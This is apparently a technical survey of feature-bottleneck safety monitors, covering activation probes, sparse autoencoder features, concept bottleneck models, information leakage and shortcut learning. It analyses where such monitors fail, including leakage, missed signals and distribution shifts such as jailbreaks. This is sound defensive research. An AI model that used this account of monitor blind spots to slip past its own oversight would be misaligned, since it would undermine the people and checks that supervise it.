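# Interpretable-Feature Bottlenecks in AI Safety Monitors: Robustness and Leakage

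## Safety monitors, probes and feature bottlenecks

A safety monitor is a classifier that runs alongside an AI model and flags dangerous requests, outputs or intentions while the model is in use. Companies that offer language models to the public need monitors because training a model to refuse harmful requests still leaves gaps that determined users find. A second language model can read every conversation, but this can double the cost of the service if the second model is about as capable as the first. A cheaper monitor reads the first model's activations, the vectors of numbers it computes internally while processing text. The model computes these anyway, so the only extra expense is a very small classifier. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes classifiers of this kind that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and its findings informed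 monitors that Google now runs in public versions of Gemini.

A monitor like this outputs a number without an explanation. If it blocks a biology student's homework question, nobody can look inside it to find the mistake. Some researchers have therefore proposed adding a layer of named features between the activations and the decision, so that the monitor can use only a handful of quantities, such as "mentions a dangerous pathogen". We call this layer a feature bottleneck. They hope it makes a monitor easier to understand and correct, and harder to fool.

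### One request through two monitors

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to keep a dangerous bacterium alive while spraying it into the air. The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector h for every token, usually with a few thousand entries. The monitor's builder picks one layer, often a middle one, and takes its vectors.

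The simplest monitor is a linear probe on these raw activations, which some papers call a dense probe. It computes

score = w·h + b

where w is a list of weights as long as h, b is a constant, and the dot means "multiply matching entries and add up the results". To find w and b, developers run the model on prompts that they have already marked as harmful or harmless, and fit the weights by logistic regression so that the harmful prompts come out high. If the bacterium request scores above a threshold τ, the system steps in, for instance by refusing to answer. It can also hand borderline scores to a slower language-model classifier and trust the probe only at the extremes.

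The builder must also choose how to get one score from a request's many tokens. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) uses probes that read only the last token, by which point the model has processed the whole prompt. The simplest probe that Kramár and colleagues describe averages the scores over all tokens. Other probes take the maximum score, which helps when a long, otherwise harmless document contains one dangerous sentence.

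A sparse-feature probe first passes h through a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites the vector as a few active features from a dictionary of thousands. It then classifies h using only a small number k of those features. *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, an early report by Bricken, Marcus and colleagues from the AI company Anthropic, shows a decision tree for prompts about biological weapons that uses only three features. One activates on mentions of dangerous pathogens, one on how to turn something into an aerosol, and one on how to keep a pathogen viable.

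The bacterium request activates all three features. Suppose their values are 3, 2 and 2, their weights are 1, 1.5 and 0.5, and the constant is −5. The score is then 3 + 3 + 1 − 5 = 2, which is above a threshold of zero, so the monitor flags the request. A reader can see how much each feature contributed to the score. The raw-activation probe also computes a sum, but it has thousands of unnamed terms.

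### Errors, AUROC and distribution shift

A monitor's false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of harmful requests that it lets through. Raising the threshold τ lowers the false positive rate and raises the false negative rate. Because most traffic is harmless, even a low false positive rate produces many false positives. At a rate of 1%, a service that receives a million harmless requests a day wrongly flags 10,000 of them. The problem is worse in cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders often ask similar questions. Kramár and colleagues therefore give the most weight to false positives on ordinary traffic when they choose a threshold.

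Researchers mostly compare monitors by AUROC (AUC in some papers), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. AUROC is the probability that the monitor gives a random harmful example a higher score than a random harmless one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC can overstate how useful a monitor is, because it averages over thresholds that no company would use. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) gives the example of a deployed classifier with an AUROC of 0.94 that caught only 30% of harmful prompts at a false positive rate of 1%.

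All of these figures also depend on the test data. Distribution shift is a difference in kind between a monitor's training data and the data it receives later. Later data that differ in this way are called "out of distribution". For a deployed monitor, the shift might be from short prompts to very long ones, from single questions to long conversations, or to a new jailbreak, meaning a wording designed to get around a model's safety training. Kantamneni and colleagues created shifts by translating test prompts into another language or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters.

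Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind divide what a probe can learn from its training set into noise, spurious correlations and true signal. Noise is specific to the training examples and fails even on new examples from the same source. A spurious correlation, or shortcut, holds on new examples from the same source but fails when the source changes. True signal still holds after that change. For example, if all the harmful prompts in a training set were in English and half the harmless ones were in French, "is in English" would be a shortcut. An ordinary held-out test set would not expose it, because the held-out prompts would follow the same pattern.

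### How a sparse autoencoder produces features

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder:

z = φ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder multiplies the activation vector h by a large matrix, adds a constant to each entry, and applies a function φ that sets most entries to zero. The result is z, the list of feature values. The decoder uses z to compute ĥ, an approximation of h. Each column of the decoder matrix W_dec is a direction in activation space, and ĥ is the sum of the columns for the few active features, each multiplied by its feature's value.

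Training requires many activations but no labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the standard version, in which the network minimises the squared distance between h and ĥ plus a penalty on the sum of the feature values. The penalty pushes most of these values to zero. Newer versions build the sparsity into φ. A Top-k SAE keeps only the few largest values for each input, while a JumpReLU SAE learns a separate cut-off for each feature.

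The dictionary has many more entries than h has dimensions. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 and a million features. SAEs are this wide because language models are hypothesized to store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. An SAE is meant to separate these features, but it may not find the ones the model actually uses. Many papers therefore call the entries of z "latents" and reserve "feature" for what the model uses. Here "feature" means an entry of the SAE's dictionary.

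Training produces features as unlabelled numbers, and another language model usually labels them afterwards. In the procedure Smith and colleagues describe, the labelling model receives texts on which a feature fires strongly, more weakly or not at all, and writes a description of what activates it. To score the description, a model uses it to predict how strongly the feature will fire on each of a set of new texts. The score is the rank correlation between the predictions and the true values. A label is therefore a hypothesis about when a feature fires, and labels vary a lot in quality.

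In *LLMSymGuard*, Aswal and Hudelot (2025) describe a feature unsuitable for a monitor. Its strongest activations all fell on the word "here" in the stock opening they had put before every prompt. They used GPT-4.1 to help separate such features from those with a recognisable theme, and wrote rules for blocking requests based on the themed ones. One rule blocks a request if at least a set number of themed features fire on the same token.

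A sparse-feature probe also needs a way to choose k features from the thousands available. Kantamneni and colleagues subtract each feature's average value on the negative training examples from its average on the positive ones, and keep the k features with the largest absolute differences. They set k to 16 for probes that a person can easily read and to 128 for better performance. They then fit a logistic regression on the chosen features to get the probe's weights.

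Smith and colleagues also tried fitting a regression with a penalty that drives most weights to zero. They adjusted the penalty until roughly k features remained, then refitted without it. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a similar penalty for a safety probe, but first divides every feature by its typical size, because otherwise a feature can be selected just for having large values. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) avoids this problem by ranking features by mutual information, which here measures how much knowing only whether a feature fired reveals about the label.

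All of these methods use the monitor's labels to choose features and to weight them. None of them changes the features themselves.

### Concept bottleneck models

The other family of feature bottlenecks is older and comes mostly from image recognition. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) predicts a set of concepts that people have named in advance, then predicts its answer from those concepts alone. Researchers were already using named attributes to recognise faces and animals in 2009, but end-to-end neural networks soon became more accurate than these methods. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the modern form. It showed how to convert almost any neural network into a CBM by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and adding a training penalty for predicting the concepts wrongly. One of the paper's models grades arthritis in knee X-rays from ten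 clinical findings such as bone spurs. Another identifies 200 bird species from 112 attributes such as wing colour.

The model is f(g(x)), where the concept encoder g turns the input x into predicted concept values ĉ and the readout f turns ĉ into a decision. A CBM for the bacterium request would need training prompts that annotators had labeled for harmfulness and for concepts like "names a pathogen" and "asks how to spread it".

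Koh and colleagues compare three ways to train the two parts:

- Independent training fits the encoder to the annotators' concepts and the readout to the annotators' concepts as well. The readout never meets the encoder's predictions until the model is in use.
- Sequential training fits the encoder first and then trains the readout on the encoder's predictions, so the readout can adapt to the encoder's habits and errors.
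- Joint training fits both at once by minimising L_task + λ·L_concept, where L_task measures errors in the final answer and L_concept measures errors in the concepts.

The weight λ sets how much concept accuracy counts during joint training. At λ = 0, the concept labels have no influence and the model is an ordinary black box with a narrow layer in the middle. As λ grows large, joint training approaches sequential training. At intermediate values, the encoder can change what information a concept value carries if that improves the final answer. Koh and colleagues used λ = 1 on the X-rays and λ = 0.01 on the birds for their main joint models.

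The form in which concepts are passed to the readout also matters. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) defines soft concepts as real values between 0 and 1, and hard concepts as those values converted to 0 or 1 using a threshold of 0.5. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) also considers logits, the unbounded scores that a model converts into probabilities. Suppose the concept "asks how to spread it" scores 0.55 for one prompt and 0.95 for another. Both scores become 1 as hard concepts, but they stay different as soft concepts. That difference might reflect uncertainty about the concept, or it might be leakage, meaning that the score carries information about something else.

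An intervention means setting a concept to a chosen value and recomputing the decision. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she sets "bone spur" to its correct value and the readout produces a new grade, with no retraining. When the readout takes logits, "true" has no natural value, so Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of that concept's training values for "present" and the 5th for "absent". They stress that an intervention changes a value inside the model and does not predict what would happen if someone changed the knee itself.

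The same operation works on a sparse-feature probe. In the made-up example above, suppose a reviewer decides that the aerosol feature fired by mistake and changes its value from 2 to 0. The score drops from 2 to −1 and the flag disappears. Correcting a feature that wrongly failed to fire is harder. Zero is a reasonable value for an absent feature, but an SAE has no annotated labels to determine how large the value of a present feature should be.

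### The three promises

*What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann et al., 2026), a survey of more than 100 works on CBMs, lists readable explanations and interventions among the design's main advantages. Researchers working on SAE monitors also hope for robustness. The case for a feature bottleneck can be stated as three claims that an experiment could refute.

If the readout is a short weighted sum, anyone can see how the features produce the decision. The calculation is harder to follow if the readout is itself a neural network, as it was in the X-ray model. Showing that the value of "mentions a dangerous pathogen" carries only that information is more difficult and requires testing. If it carries nothing else, someone who knows the weights and the true concepts should be able to predict the monitor's decision without access to the activations.

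Researchers test whether correcting a feature corrects the decision by replacing wrong feature values with right ones and counting how often the decision improves. A monitor can fail this test even when every feature has a sensible label, because the readout may have learned to depend on something in the old values that the corrected ones lack.

**A few meaningful features resist shortcuts better than a dense vector does.** Smith and colleagues had assumed that "harmful intent" is a fairly simple combination of basic concepts such as danger and violence, and that a good SAE would give each concept its own feature or small cluster of features. A probe limited to a few features should then settle on the important ones, whereas a dense probe has thousands of weights that can fit faint accidental patterns. Koh and colleagues make a related argument for CBMs. Many bird species share a wing colour,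 so a model that learns wing colour sees it against many backgrounds, even if each species always appears against the same one. To test either argument, researchers train a bottlenecked model and an unrestricted one on the same data and compare them after a distribution shift.

The promise that a bottleneck will reduce reliance on shortcuts has the weakest theoretical support of the three. Nothing in an SAE's training separates true signal from shortcuts, and a shortcut such as "is in English" could easily have its own clean feature. If a probe were limited to a few features, training would then favor that feature. Koh and colleagues themselves say they would not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust.

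### What carries over between the two bottlenecks

Most controlled experiments on feature bottlenecks used CBMs, while most recent proposals for monitoring language models use SAEs, so their similarity matters. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) argue in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* that the two share a geometry, since both describe activations as non-negative combinations of a set of directions. Some hybrids use an SAE's dictionary as the concept layer of a CBM.

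CBMs and SAEs get their directions in very different ways, though. In a standard CBM, people choose the concepts and annotate the data, and the encoder may train jointly with the task. An SAE normally trains only to reconstruct activations, without the monitor's labels, and stays frozen afterwards, so its features are whatever helped with reconstruction. Those features can also change from one run to the next. Rocchi and colleagues note that small changes in sparsity or dictionary size can yield very different dictionaries that reconstruct about equally well.

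A finding about CBMs therefore applies to an SAE monitor only where the same mechanism operates in both. Joint training lets the final task push extra information into a CBM's concept values, which cannot happen with a frozen SAE. A sparse-feature probe is most similar to a sequentially trained CBM with soft concepts, where the encoder is also fixed before the readout is trained, and the readout can use any information in the real numbers it receives. The two still differ because a CBM's encoder is trained to make each value match its name, while an SAE's encoder is trained to preserve as much of h as it can, and its features are named afterwards.

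## Theory: what can pass through a bottleneck and what is lost

Information theory gives a precise meaning to both faults of a feature bottleneck, carrying too much and dropping too much. Its basic quantity is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. For a label y,

H(y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

with one term for each value that y can take. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. If 1% of the requests to a chatbot are harmful, the label "harmful" has an entropy of only about 0.08 bits, because a guess of "harmless" is nearly always right. The conditional entropy H(y | c) is the average uncertainty about y that remains for someone who knows c. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

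I(y; c) = H(y) − H(y | c)

The mutual information between c and y is zero when they are independent, and it never exceeds the entropy of either. It counts every kind of statistical dependence, however hard that dependence would be to use. Even a thoroughly scrambled copy of y has as much information about y as a plain copy, if the scrambling is reversible.

### Leakage as conditional mutual information

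Leakage is whatever the model's concept values reveal about the label beyond what the true concepts reveal. Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, and Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, write it the same way:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

The first term is the uncertainty about the label given the annotators' concepts c. The second is the uncertainty given both c and the encoder's values ĉ. If ĉ adds no information about the label, the terms are equal and the leakage is zero.

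A small example shows how a concept can be perfectly accurate and still leak. Let c mean "names a pathogen" and y mean "harmful", and treat them as independent fair coins. That is unrealistic, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. Suppose the encoder outputs

ĉ = 0.1 + 0.7c + 0.1y

| Names a pathogen (c) | Harmful (y) | Encoder's value (ĉ) | Rounded at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
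| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |

Thresholding ĉ at 0.5 always gives the correct concept c. But the four values of ĉ are all different, so ĉ also determines the label y. Knowing c alone leaves one bit of uncertainty about y, which seeing ĉ removes. The encoder therefore leaks one bit, which is all the information in the label.

Whether a readout can use that bit depends on its form. As ĉ rises through its four values, y alternates between 0 and 1, so a single threshold gets at most three of the four cases right, while a decision tree with three splits gets all four. A linear readout can also succeed if the model has a second score for a near-duplicate concept, say ĉ₂ = 0.1 + 0.7c. Subtracting this from the first score leaves 0.1y, and multiplying by ten gives y exactly. The second score contains no information about y, but it lets the readout cancel the part of the first score that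 concerns the pathogen. An auditor might well notice weights of +10 and −10 on two versions of the same concept, but with a hundred concepts the cancellation could be spread across many small weights.

Rounding ĉ to 0 or 1 recovers c and removes the leak. The readout then predicts y no better than chance, because c is unrelated to y in this example.

Joint training can produce a leaky encoder without anyone designing one, because it minimises L_task + λ·L_concept, and leaking can lower that total. With both losses measured as cross-entropy in natural logarithms, an encoder that outputs exactly c has a concept loss of 0 and a task loss of 0.69, the same as guessing a fair coin flip. The leaky encoder has a concept loss of about 0.16 and, with a flexible enough readout, a task loss near 0, so its total is much lower at λ = 1. Raising λ above about 4.2 would make this particular encoder's total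 higher, but training could then find an encoder with a fainter leak. For example, the values 0.001 + 0.997c + 0.001y leak the same whole bit at a concept loss of about 0.0015. In practice, noise and limits on the size of the weights make such faint traces hard to use, so strong concept supervision should help, but it doesn't guarantee that nothing leaks.

Researchers disagree about whether hard concepts can leak. Parisini and colleagues hold that a hard model cannot leak, because its encoder learns separately from the task and passes on only 0s and 1s. Makonnen and colleagues cite earlier work in which hard concepts did leak, though less than soft ones. The formula allows for both. Suppose an encoder misses pathogen names mainly in harmful requests, because the writers disguise the names. Its errors then depend on y, so I(y; ĉ | c) is above zero even though every value is 0 or 1. A readout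 can learn to use those errors if it is trained on the encoder's own outputs, but not if it is trained on the annotators' concepts.

Makonnen and colleagues estimate the conditional mutual information by training one classifier to predict y from c and another to predict y from c and ĉ together, then subtracting their average log losses. On synthetic data in which they controlled the amount of leakage, the estimates mostly rose and fell as they should, most steadily with gradient-boosted trees. A few were negative, which conditional mutual information can never be. Ragkousis and Parbhoo first grow a decision tree on the true 0-or-1 concepts. They then use the soft values to split its leaves further, and count the information gained from each extra split as leakage. This shows where leakage occurs, so for a monitor it could identify the kinds of request for which the concept list is too short.

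### Scoring concepts one at a time

Parisini and colleagues define two scores that attach to individual concepts. The first is concepts-task leakage:

CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i, y) − I(c_i, y)] / H(y))

CTL is the information the predicted concept carries about the label, minus the information the true concept carries, divided by the label's entropy. In the example, the true concept carries no information about the label and the predicted one carries the full bit, so CTL is 1. A negative difference means the encoder has learned the concept badly, which is a different fault from leakage, so the formula sets it to zero.

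The second score, interconcept leakage, makes the same comparison between pairs of concepts:

ICL_ij = max(0, I(ĉ_i, ĉ_j) / √(H(ĉ_i)H(ĉ_j)) − I(c_i, c_j) / √(H(c_i)H(c_j)))

The score is positive if "names a pathogen" and "asks how to spread it" are only loosely related in the annotations but closely related in the encoder's outputs. Other papers give different versions of the score. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) divides both terms by the entropies of the predicted concepts, so its figures are not comparable with the originals. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the condition for interconcept leakage as I(Ĉ_i; C_i) > I(C_i; C_i). No encoder can meet that condition, because the right-hand side is the entropy of C_i, which is the most information any variable can carry about C_i. The formula probably contains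 a subscript error.

The per-concept scores and the conditional definition can disagree. Suppose the value for "names a pathogen" also tracks whether the user asks how to spread it. CTL counts that as leakage because it compares the value with the pathogen concept alone. I(y; ĉ | c) does not count it if "asks how to spread it" is also on the annotators' list, because c includes all the true concepts. CTL is therefore better for checking whether each value measures only the concept it is named after, while the conditional definition is better for checking only whether the decision uses anything outside the list.

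Averaging CTL over concepts can also hide a leak. Including the second, clean score from the example lowers the average from 1 to 0.5. With 99 clean concepts and one leaking concept, the average is 0.01, although the label still leaks completely. For a monitor, reporting the maximum over concepts would be safer.

CTL and ICL can also miss a subtler form of leakage. Let r be another fair coin, unrelated to anything else. One concept score contains a faint trace of r, and a second contains a trace of s, which equals r when the request is harmless and its opposite when the request is harmful. Each trace is independent of y, and the two are independent of each other, so CTL and ICL are both zero, but comparing the traces reveals y exactly. Ordinary training may rarely produce such a code, but low CTL and ICL scores do not rule it out.

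A model can also score low on leakage because its predictions don't depend on its concepts, so training doesn't push extra information into them. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied both measures to several kinds of concept model, and an energy-based one scored close to zero. The paper attributes this to the model predicting the label from the image and not from its concepts.

### Sufficient but not minimal

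Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training objective itself. The concept penalty rewards an encoder when someone could recover the true concept from its value. In statistical terms, it makes the value *sufficient* for the concept. Nothing in the objective rewards the encoder for leaving other things out. A value is *minimal* if it contains nothing about the input beyond the concept, which means that

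I(ĉ_j; x | c_j) = 0

In the worst case, a single real number could encode the entire input and still satisfy the concept penalty perfectly. The layer has few units, but each can hold any amount of information because its value is a real number.

This condition is stricter than zero leakage because it excludes everything unrelated to the concept, including details that don't help predict the current label. Those details could still matter to a monitor, since a readout later retrained for another purpose might use them.

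Almudévar and colleagues add the missing penalty. A small extra component predicts each concept value from the true concept alone, and training penalizes the encoder for deviating from that prediction. For a yes-or-no concept, this amounts to pulling the value towards +3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent. Two inputs with the same concept label then get nearly the same value, which carries almost no other information about them.

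The price depends on how much of the label the concepts explain. Because ĉ is a function of the input x, the chain rule for mutual information gives

I(y; x | c) = I(y; ĉ | c) + I(y; x | ĉ, c)

The left side is the information the input provides about the label beyond what the true concepts provide. The first term on the right is the part that leaks through the concept values, and the second is the part the bottleneck loses, so reducing one increases the other. If a monitor's concepts leave out something relevant to the label, that information either leaks through the values of other concepts or is lost.

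In the coin example, the left side is one bit, which the soft score leaks completely and the rounded score loses. Something similar happened in an experiment by Almudévar and colleagues, where the task was to name the shape of an object in an image and the concepts said little about shape. An ordinary CBM was right 99.9% of the time, but accuracy fell to 24.9% under the strongest version of the new penalty, although both models predicted every concept perfectly. Almudévar and colleagues see the lower accuracy as more honest, because it shows how little the concepts could support. In a safety monitor, the same drop would mean missed attacks, and fixing it would require a longer list of concepts.

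Both sides of the equation are zero only if the concept list is complete. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that incomplete lists are normal, because annotation is expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need, and defends some leakage as benign. Completeness seems particularly hard to achieve in safety, where a list covering biological weapons, for example, has to anticipate methods that attackers haven't thought of yet.

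*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses related penalties and reports less leakage together with higher accuracy on both concepts and labels. This is compatible with the equation, which describes the information available, not how well a network learns from limited data. A penalty that discourages overfitting can improve accuracy, but it can't supply information about the label that is missing from the concepts.

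### Leakage without a task gradient

This incentive is absent with a frozen SAE, because its encoder is not trained on the monitor's labels. But its features are named only after training, so training does not make them minimal representations of the concepts they are named after either, or even sufficient ones.

When there are more features than dimensions in h, the features' directions have to overlap, so most features pick up a little of their neighbours. The function φ sets small values to zero, which removes these contributions while a feature is off, but once the feature is on, they add to its value. For example, the pathogen feature might have a value of 3.0 on a history essay about the plague and 3.4 on a request for instructions that involve the same bacterium. The feature's name is correct in both cases, so a labelling model would have no evidence against it. A readout can still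 learn to treat 3.4 differently from 3.0, or to subtract a second pathogen feature to isolate the difference. The arithmetic is the same as in the coin example, but here the trace is accidental.

Feature selection makes such accidents matter more. If a developer ranks 131,000 features by how well they separate harmful from harmless training prompts and keeps the best 16, the ranking favors features that track the label for whatever reason. A pathogen feature contaminated by "asks for instructions" will rank above a pure one. The monitor's labels therefore influence which impurities enter the bottleneck.

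Recording only whether each feature is on or off discards the features' magnitudes, but the layer can still carry a lot of information. Sixteen on/off features can form 65,536 patterns, and a flexible readout could assign each pattern a meaning that is absent from the feature labels.

Leakage is harder to measure on an SAE than on a CBM, since I(y; ĉ | c) and CTL both need annotated concepts. Someone would have to mark, prompt by prompt, whether each feature's verbal label applies. Even then, a positive score might mean that the feature is impure or that its label is badly worded.

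### Less information, but not always less useful

For information loss there is a firm result. The SAE computes z from h alone, so the features cannot reveal anything about the label that the activations do not:

I(y; z) ≤ I(y; h)

By the data-processing inequality, I(y; z) ≤ I(y; h), so features z computed from activations h cannot carry more information about y than the activations do. The gap between the two sides is I(y; h | z), the information about y that the activations add once the features are known. Keeping only k features or reducing them to on or off can widen this gap.

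A sparse code almost certainly loses some information. Suppose h has 2,000 entries and the SAE keeps 64 features active. As long as the same 64 stay active, z depends on h through only 64 numbers, and h can change in more than 1,900 other directions without affecting z. Those directions may or may not matter for safety. An SAE can reproduce 99% of the variation in its activations and still omit a signal that accounts for less than 1% of it.

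The inequality bounds what an ideal reader could learn using a method of any complexity, but not what a *linear* reader can learn. Because the function φ makes the encoder nonlinear, a linear probe on SAE features may learn things that a linear probe on activations cannot, even if the features contain less information and are close to linear.

One dimension is enough for a counterexample. Let h be −1, 0 or 1, and let a request be harmful when h is −1 or 1. No linear probe on h can separate the two classes, because the harmless value lies between the two harmful ones. Now let the two features be max(0, h) and max(0, −h). Their sum is 1 for every harmful request and 0 for every harmless one, so a linear readout with a threshold of 0.5 makes no errors. The features contain the same information as h, but in a form that a linear readout can use.

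The comparison can even run the other way. Write a dense probe's score in terms of the SAE's reconstruction ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec:

w·h + b = (W_decᵀ w)·z + (w·b_dec + b) + w·(h − ĥ)

The first two terms on the right are a linear readout of the features, so a linear probe on *all* the features can match any dense probe except for the last term. That term is the part of the score that depends on what the SAE failed to reconstruct. If reconstruction were perfect, the SAE probe could learn everything the dense probe could, and sometimes more.

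The remaining pessimistic argument rests on two practical points. First, reconstruction is never perfect, and experiments have to determine how much this degrades a monitor's performance. Second, the matching readout usually needs a nonzero weight on nearly every feature, so a probe with 16 features can't use it. The requirement for a short, readable list of features restricts the probe most.

### What sparsity protects against

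That restriction might also help. A linear probe on activations with 2,000 entries can fit 2,000 randomly labelled prompts without an error, so it can easily learn noise from a small training set. A probe that may use only 16 of 131,000 features can fit far fewer random labels, on the order of a few hundred, even though it can choose which features to use. Statistical learning theory therefore supports the hope that sparse probes will be less prone to learning noise, at least when training data are scarce.

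Shortcuts are a different problem because more data from the same source won't help. Arguing that sparsity protects against them requires the extra assumption that true signals have cleaner features than shortcuts do.

Sparsity favors whatever the dictionary represents compactly. Suppose the probe can use only one feature, and the shortcut is again "is in English". If harmful intent has its own feature while English is scattered over fifty weak ones, the selection step will choose harmful intent, and the monitor will keep working when the languages change. In the reverse case it will choose English, and the monitor may do worse than a dense probe, which could have combined the fifty weak signals of harm with the shortcut.

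There are reasons to doubt that this will usually be the true signal. An SAE learns the features that help most with reconstruction, which are probably common and conspicuous properties of text, such as its language, format and subject. A company's policy groups malware, fraud and nerve agents together as "harmful", but a model might represent them as dozens of unrelated topics. The premise would be more plausible if safety training had given the model a compact representation of harmfulness. Even then, the model's version might differ slightly from the policy's. A feature that agrees with the policy on 98% of training prompts would look ideal in training, but the monitor would make many errors on traffic where prompts like the remaining 2% are common.

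For monitors, it helps to distinguish leakage from shortcuts. Makonnen and colleagues describe leakage as an instance of shortcut learning, while Espinosa Zarlenga objects that shortcuts affect neural networks in general and that treating the two as the same thing obscures where they come from. If "asks for instructions" leaks into the pathogen feature, the monitor's explanation is wrong, but its decisions may still be accurate on new data. If a monitor uses a feature named "is in English", nothing has leaked, but the monitor will fail as soon as attackers switch to French. In the second case, a person reading the list of features could see the problem and delete the feature.

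### What a safety decision loses

Mutual information treats every bit about the label alike, but some mistakes cost more than others. Li and Shen (2026), in *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*, measure the loss in terms of the decision. They study a controller that reads a few SAE features and chooses whether a language model should assist with a request, ask for clarification or decline. Each choice has a loss between 0 and 1, depending on how good and how safe the resulting response is. They then compare four average losses:

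- the lowest possible with full knowledge of the situation, the policy and the evidence
- the lowest possible for any rule that sees only the controller's input
- the lowest possible for a restricted family of rules, such as linear ones
- the loss of the rule that training actually produced

The step from the first to the second is the information gap, which no improvement to the controller can close. The next step is the accessibility gap, which a more flexible rule could close, and the last is the fitting gap, which better training could close. A poor result from a sparse-feature probe could come from any of these three gaps.

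For on/off features, the calculation is exact. Requests with the same pattern of features must get the same treatment, so one finds the best single action for each pattern and averages the losses. Two of the requests that Li and Shen tested came under the same policy and activated neither of two selected features:

| Request | Ask | Decline | Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a respectful acknowledgment, offer accessible meeting formats and refer the person to the right office | 0.350 | 0.525 | 0.000 |
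| Write a fake clinician's letter to get approval without review | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.800 |

A controller that could tell the two cases apart would assist with the first and decline the second, for an average loss of 0.05. A controller that sees only the features has to treat them alike, and its best option is to decline both, for an average loss of 0.3125. The pair was chosen afterwards as an illustration, so it shows how the loss arises but not how often.

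The main test used 96 written situations from eight policy areas that were not used to select the features. SmolLM2, a small open language model, wrote a response for each possible action, and two people rated the responses for safety, adherence to the policy, usefulness, accuracy and overall quality. The controller received the policy text as well as the features. With full information, the best choices had an average loss of 0.186. The table shows how much the restriction to on/off features added to this loss for two SAEs that differed only in the randomness of their training.

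| On/off features | Added loss, first SAE | Added loss, second SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.117 | 0.108 |
| 4 | 0.097 | 0.052 |
| 8 | 0.065 | 0.012 |
| 16 | 0.016 | 0.000 |
| 32 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

With two features, the loss was more than 50% higher than necessary. On an earlier set of 80 situations, some from the areas used to select features, the added loss was only about 0.035. Counting only the safety ratings, the added loss on the 96 situations was 0.052 and 0.031, so much of the damage was to policy adherence and usefulness.

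Two on/off features form four patterns, and in principle three are enough to identify the best of three actions. The problem was how these particular features divided the requests. Li and Shen had ranked features by how useful each was alone, which does not necessarily find the best pair.

The zeros at the bottom of the table are less encouraging than they look, because each policy covered only about 12 situations. With 16 or 32 features, nearly every situation can have its own pattern, and the "best possible rule" is then a lookup table of the right action for each one. That lookup table would be no use on a new request.

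This problem is most severe with real-valued features. If no two situations in a test have exactly the same feature values, a lookup table always matches the full-information result, so the measured information gap is zero however poor the features are. Li and Shen prove this. They also show that one can sort the real values into bins and measure the gap between bins, but applying the result to the original values requires a known limit on how fast the expected losses change within each bin. They do not establish such a limit for their SAEs, so their measured gaps apply only to on/off features, and the information lost by a monitor that reads real values remains unknown.

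The form of the readout also mattered. In a test on Qwen2.5, another small model, with 16 on/off features and automatic scoring, information missing from the features added 0.060 to the loss. Restricting the controller to linear rules, the short weighted sums that make a monitor easy to read, added almost as much (0.047), and imperfect fitting added 0.022. Allowing the rule to consider pairs of features cut the 0.047 to 0.007.

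This does not establish that the SAE caused the loss, because the comparison was with the full written situation, not with the model's activations. The distinctions may have been absent from the activations, in which case a raw-activation probe would have missed them too. Or they may have been lost in the encoder, in the choice of features, or in the conversion to on/off values.

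## Experiments on leakage and shortcuts in concept models

In 2021, a year after the modern CBM appeared, two groups showed that its concept values could carry far more information than the concepts themselves. In the simpler demonstration, from *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained one network to score images of handwritten digits on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They then trained a second network to predict from those two scores whether the digit was odd or even. The data contained no 4s or 5s, and half the digits were odd, so the true concept values would have allowed only 50% accuracy, but the second network reached 69%.

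Training on the parity task could not have put this information into the scores, because the first network had finished training before the second one started. The scores contained it anyway because a soft score reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not a 4", and images that are not 4s lie at many different distances from it. The score for "4" had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction of variation among the images, and that direction alone predicts parity with 86% accuracy. Because the scorer was frozen, as an SAE is, the digit experiment is more relevant to monitors than many later experiments that depend on joint training.

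Mahinpei and colleagues also tested a concept list that left out a relevant concept. They drew three independent random numbers, defined a concept for whether each was positive, and set the label to 1 if at least two were. A jointly trained CBM with only the first two concepts reached an AUROC of 0.999, while a network given the true values of those two concepts reached 0.875. The extra information came through the CBM's two concept values, each of which predicted the missing third concept with an AUROC of about 0.75, although the three concepts were independent. Adding an unlabelled unit to carry the missing information did not help. The unit did not reliably learn the third concept, and it sometimes carried information about the other two.

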